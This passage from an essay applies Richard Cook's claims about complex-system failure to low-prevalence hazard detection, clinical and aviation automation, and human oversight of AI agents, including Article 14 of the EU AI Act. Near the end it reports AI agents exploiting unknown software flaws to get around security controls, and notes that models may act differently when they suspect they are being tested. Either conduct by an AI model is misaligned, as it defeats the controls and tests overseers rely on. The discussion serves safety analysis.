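All of these surgical studies count deaths, and KC and colleagues had no data on near misses. The studies are evidence against relying on accidents as a way to learn, which Cook did not propose, and they do not test his claim about smaller failures.

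### Hazards that people rarely see

If practitioners need contact with hazards to recognise them, people who seldom meet a hazard should be worse at spotting it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested something close to this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the proportion of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets that searchers missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

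Experts in a real clinic show a similar effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the session. The session differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

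Some of the laboratory effect comes from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that searchers speed up when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. But the basic finding has held up. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, though there were signs that small studies had exaggerated it. Professionals showed it about as much as novices.

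The analysis also raises a difficulty for Cook, because an accurate sense that accidents are rare could easily make a practitioner less watchful. Searchers shifted further when they learned after every image whether they had been right. This feedback taught them how rare the targets were, and they seem to have missed more of them as a result. In one sense they were better calibrated, because they knew more accurately how often the hazard occurred. Cook would presumably answer that calibration also includes knowing what a hazard looks like and what happens if one misses it, but point 18 does not make this distinction.

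A study of colonoscopy suggests that experienced doctors can also lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. They counted how often the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when working without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4 percent) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648.

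Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the study was observational, and the review points out that seasonal variation, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain it. The study also covered only one country and a few months. Even if the AI did cause the drop, the study is better evidence for Cook's point 13, that expertise changes with technology, than for point 18, because nobody measured whether the doctors had come across fewer failures.

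### How safe systems can supply experience

If Cook is right, making a system safer creates a problem, because its practitioners then see less failure. At the accident rate in Boeing's figures for 2007 to 2016, a pilot who made 15,000 flights would have about a 2 percent chance of being in an accident. This lack of experience with accidents would matter little if small failures stayed common, as they have in aviation. But Cook observes in point 14 that organisations often use new technology to remove frequent, minor failures, and that this can lead to rare, severe ones. Removing the minor failures would also take away the experience that point 18 relies on most.

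Simulation can replace some of that experience. Crews can practise an engine failure as often as they like, and Cook's role-play let hospital staff work through a crash that had already happened to somebody else. But a simulator contains only the failures its designers thought of, and Cook warns in point 14 that the failures new technology brings are hard to foresee. Practising old accidents may also leave a crew confident about the wrong things.

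Another answer is to plant test cases in ordinary work. Many countries require airport scanners to project fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, and screeners learn at once when they have caught one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with letters on a screen. In one experiment, 81 people searched for either of two rare letters, one of which made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Planting raised detection of that letter from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could easily be chance.

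Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help mainly by making people think such targets are more common than they are. This makes searchers' sense of the hazard less accurate, but in a useful direction. The method also seems to need a fair number of planted cases that resemble the real danger. The radiologists in the 2013 study had 50 extra cancer cases mixed into nine months of work and still missed 30 percent of them. Planting targets may not beat simpler remedies, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it led to no more detections than having two people check each scan.

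Reviewing incidents suits Cook's argument better, because they come from the current system and can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate or plant. A review also reaches people who weren't there. If KC and colleagues are right, those people may learn more from the incident than the practitioner involved.

But a review depends on people reporting what went wrong. Workarounds like the nurses' in the last section hide many small failures, and people keep quiet about others because they fear blame. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy.

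Somebody also has to see the event as a failure. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. Early the next year foam broke off Columbia, which was destroyed with its crew of seven, and investigators held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai uses the two flights as an example in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). He does not recommend seeking out failure, but he advises organisations to study small failures and near misses. His study with Madsen also found that organisations are poor at learning from small failures and near misses.

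## What the claims imply for people who oversee AI

Cook died in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his warnings about automation concern older machines. In point 14, he warns that technology introduced to prevent small failures can lead to rare, severe ones. He adds that people then struggle to see what the technology contributed, because the organisation may have changed several other things before the first such accident.

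A machine can introduce a new kind of failure. One infusion device kept delivering a drug while it appeared to be off, so a clinician who trusted the display would have believed the patient was getting none. Adaptive Capacity Labs calls this "fail-active" misbehavior, in which a faulty machine keeps acting instead of stopping.

In 2011, Cook argued publicly against trusting new technology. He served on a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government. The panel examined health IT, such as electronic patient records and the software doctors use to order drugs. American Medical News (2011) reported that the panel favoured delaying regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and that Cook dissented. In *Dissenting Statement*, Cook (2012) recommended that the FDA regulate all health IT as Class III medical devices, the class that includes external defibrillators.

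Vendors promoted the software as a way to prevent clinicians' errors, so by their own account it was important enough to meet the legal test for Class III. American hospitals and clinics were also on course to use it for every patient, whereas most devices affect a few hundred or a few thousand people. The software had already killed or maimed some patients. Cook could not say how many, because nobody had looked systematically and vendors, unlike device makers, did not have to report harm.

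In one case he describes, a patient's record contained a real ultrasound report from a scan several weeks older than the record. The report appeared to show a failed pregnancy. A few days after that record, doctors performed a procedure to empty her womb. Four weeks later, another scan showed that she was 21 weeks pregnant. The fetus, delivered at 26 weeks, was damaged.

In his dissent, Cook wanted the government to regulate the software. He conceded that a new classification would not fix the problems, but he thought it would expose them. This position puts him closer to Leveson than the treatise suggests, because someone who had read only point 17 might expect him to rely on clinicians to work around bad software.

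### From hospital software to AI agents

Dan Hendrycks's AI safety textbook includes Cook's treatise in its readings on complex systems, according to the book's website, AI Safety Book. Woods, Cook's long-time collaborator, has done more to apply their shared ideas. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), he applies resilience engineering to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He argues that agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that more capable agents will do more damage when they misbehave. He also repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning that a literal-minded machine does the right thing for the situation it assumes, even when the real situation is different. Much of this is assertion, since the work is a set of slides.

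*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on related research into disasters to argue that a good score on a safety benchmark describes only one component, the AI model, and does not show that the people, software and incentives around it form a safe system. Cook says much the same about components in point 16.

### Reviewing work at the speed of AI

Human oversight means people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Cook's first claim suggests these people will usually have two jobs, although he did not say so. An engineer who approves an AI's code is responsible for keeping faults out, but how quickly she approves it also affects how much work her team delivers.

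AI could soon give her far more to review. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI to keep its services running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that software organisations aim to quadruple the number of code changes by having AI plan, write, review and submit them. Unless those organisations hire more reviewers, an engineer who once spent eight hours checking a day's changes would have two hours to check the same number.

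Suppose a team requires an engineer to read every line of code. On busy days she skims long changes and nothing breaks, so skimming becomes normal, much as starting an operation without a free bed did in one of Cook and Rasmussen's cases. Probably nobody will question the skimming until a fault gets through and causes an outage.

Google's own engineers doubt that such a rule can last. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that engineers can't keep reading code line by line when there is four or ten times as much of it, and that trying to do so tires reviewers and leads to "rubber-stamping". They give no measurements of this. They propose that engineers approve designs and policies instead, and that separate AI agents write and test the code. Engineers would then have far less to read, but a sound design can still produce faulty code, and the company would depend on the testing agent to notice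 the faults.

### When a person and an AI miss the same things

We can also infer from Cook's second claim that adding a human approver does not by itself make an AI system safe. If safety depends on how the parts of a system work together, the approver's contribution to safety depends on which of the AI's mistakes the approver catches.

The case for pairing people with AI often rests on a simple calculation, which Radpour (2026) uses in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to argue that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer. Suppose that out of 100 hazards, a researcher working alone misses 20 and an AI misses 30. If the AI is no more or less likely to miss her 20 than the others, it misses 30 percent of them, so together they miss only 6 of the 100 hazards.

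This calculation is wrong if the researcher and the AI find the same hazards hard to spot. At worst, the 30 hazards the AI misses include all 20 that the researcher misses, so the pair still miss 20. Radpour recognises this danger but expects the errors of an AI that only advises to be largely unrelated to lapses in human attention. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, which shows that the pairing can work but not that errors are unrelated in general. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small probabilities of failure in this way and then ignore the risk.

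The researcher may also become less careful because the AI is there. If their errors are unrelated, the AI misses 24 hazards that she would have caught alone. Suppose she acts on all its warnings but lets half of those 24 pass because the AI didn't flag them. Together they then miss 6 + 12 = 18 hazards, barely fewer than the 20 she would miss alone. If she lets more than about 58 percent of the 24 pass, she would do better without the AI.

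Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods tested how people respond to wrong AI advice, and describe the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases each. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes marking the relevant data, and with both. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave higher ratings to the patients who turned out to be emergencies.

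Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. The researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases, so a fall of 100 percent means they could no longer tell them apart, and a larger fall means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

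The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, which is the pattern Radpour hopes for. But once participants saw its wrong predictions, they got those cases wrong too, so people and AI no longer made different errors. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the notes made very little difference even when they did not support the prediction.

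Most participants were students looking at old records, and nurses at a bedside have other information. The figures also come from the extremes of the algorithm's performance. If the algorithm always performed at one extreme or the other, the midpoints of the ranges imply that nurses would do better on average with it as long as it misled them in fewer than about 36 percent of cases. A hospital could therefore measure an average improvement while the tool caused occasional disasters, which is the trade Cook describes in point 14.

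Pilots have worked much longer with automation that can be wrong. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, and Woods lists their findings. Automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover, or hid another system's faulty behaviour. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state, making it harder for the crew to take over. Complexity also hid links between systems, so backups that looked independent could fail together. Crews played a central part in resolving these problems by reconfiguring the automation.

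These eighteen events do not show how often automation helps or harms on ordinary flights, and Woods also helped to develop the approach that both studies support. Still, the aviation findings suggest that an overseer needs to know what the automation is doing, and that an off switch may not be enough if she has to take over a system already in trouble.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system. The article mentions the need to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

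None of this applies yet, because an amendment to the Act has delayed the high-risk rules. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association.

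Article 14 addresses automation bias, so Morey and colleagues are a little unfair when they complain that it calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects people's decisions. But being aware of the bias may not help much. The nurses had not consciously handed their decisions to the AI, and they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. A company could give its overseers every power in Article 14 and still not know how many of the system's errors they catch. To find out, it would have to test people and AI together, including on cases the AI gets badly wrong, as Morey and colleagues recommend.

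### Overseers who seldom see failure

Cook's third claim is that experience with failure keeps practitioners calibrated. If he is right, people who oversee a very reliable AI will gradually lose that calibration because they rarely see it fail. Cook did not make this prediction, but it fits the finding that searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It may also fit the fall in Polish endoscopists' unaided detection after AI was introduced.

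An experiment with recruiters suggests the same. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, recruiters with a visibly flawed AI stayed vigilant, spent longer on each application and learned the AI's weaknesses, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who ran the study, does not recommend giving people worse AI. Planting known errors in a good AI's work might have a similar effect with fewer drawbacks, though studies of planted targets in visual search have had mixed results.

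Future overseers also have to learn the work they will oversee. Kevin Crowston, who studies how AI changes the way software developers learn, told Scientific American that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills. Cook argues in point 13 that a system must keep producing new experts, which would be harder if beginners never did the kind of work that experts review.

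Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially when people can no longer do the work at the required scale. They want engineers to design safe limits for AI instead. Whether they are right depends on how often engineers still have to step in and what they find when they do. Morey and colleagues report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, which is awkward for Cook. People can work for years without much experience of failure, but an employer still can't assume that a veteran will make a good overseer.

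### Letting agents respond first

Cook called human practitioners the adaptable element of complex systems. That was fair in 1998, but AI agents can now do some of the adapting. Google's AI Operator investigates alerts, chooses a remedy and checks whether it worked. If it didn't, the agent investigates again and tries another. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run across thousands of incidents, though they do not give the share it resolved. The agent acts alone on minor incidents and needs a person's approval for critical operations. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude one evening why about 44 tests were not running. Claude traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning.

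Tane (2026) goes further in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, proposing that agents respond to every alert and page a person only when they meet something "genuinely novel". He argues that companies keep the number of alerts low because each one may wake an engineer. An agent could check thousands of weak signals and catch a slow deterioration that people would have ignored. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a company on it, but engineers who have been woken by false alarms will see its appeal.

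He suggests that teams start by giving an agent their noisiest alert for two weeks and counting how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent had missed. This would test routine work well, but teams would learn almost nothing from it about the kind of failure point 14 covers, a complicated one that happens once in two years.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about reliability, replies in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He agrees that agents will fix many incidents but fears that one day they will meet one they cannot handle, try to fix it anyway and make it worse before any person gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still intervening. As evidence that agents pursue their goals in ways people do not expect, he cites a recent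 security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls.

Google has built defences against part of this. Its engineers can press a "red button" that pauses all agents' actions, and a separate control system checks each proposed action and sends risky ones to a person. When AI Operator gives up, it hands over a record of its investigation. With these measures, engineers should not have to fight the agents, but they would still have to work out what had happened. If agents have handled all the small incidents for years, the engineers will also have had less practice than their predecessors. Hochstein is making a prediction, and neither he nor Tane has data on how often such an incident would occur.

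### Failures that nobody could learn from

Cook's third claim depends on people surviving enough failures to learn from them. Some AI researchers fear accidents that would allow no second attempt, such as permanently losing control of a system more capable than its overseers. Kroll and colleagues reject this framing of AI risk because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. Still, if such an accident happened, nobody could use it to improve the next response.

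Cook would probably have answered that people should learn from smaller failures, which is what point 18 best supports. The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face was one of these, and engineers can study it in detail. But smaller failures teach people about a catastrophe only if the two develop in similar ways, and nobody knows whether they would. Deliberate tests are also limited, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Monitoring models in real use may not make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening in several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems.
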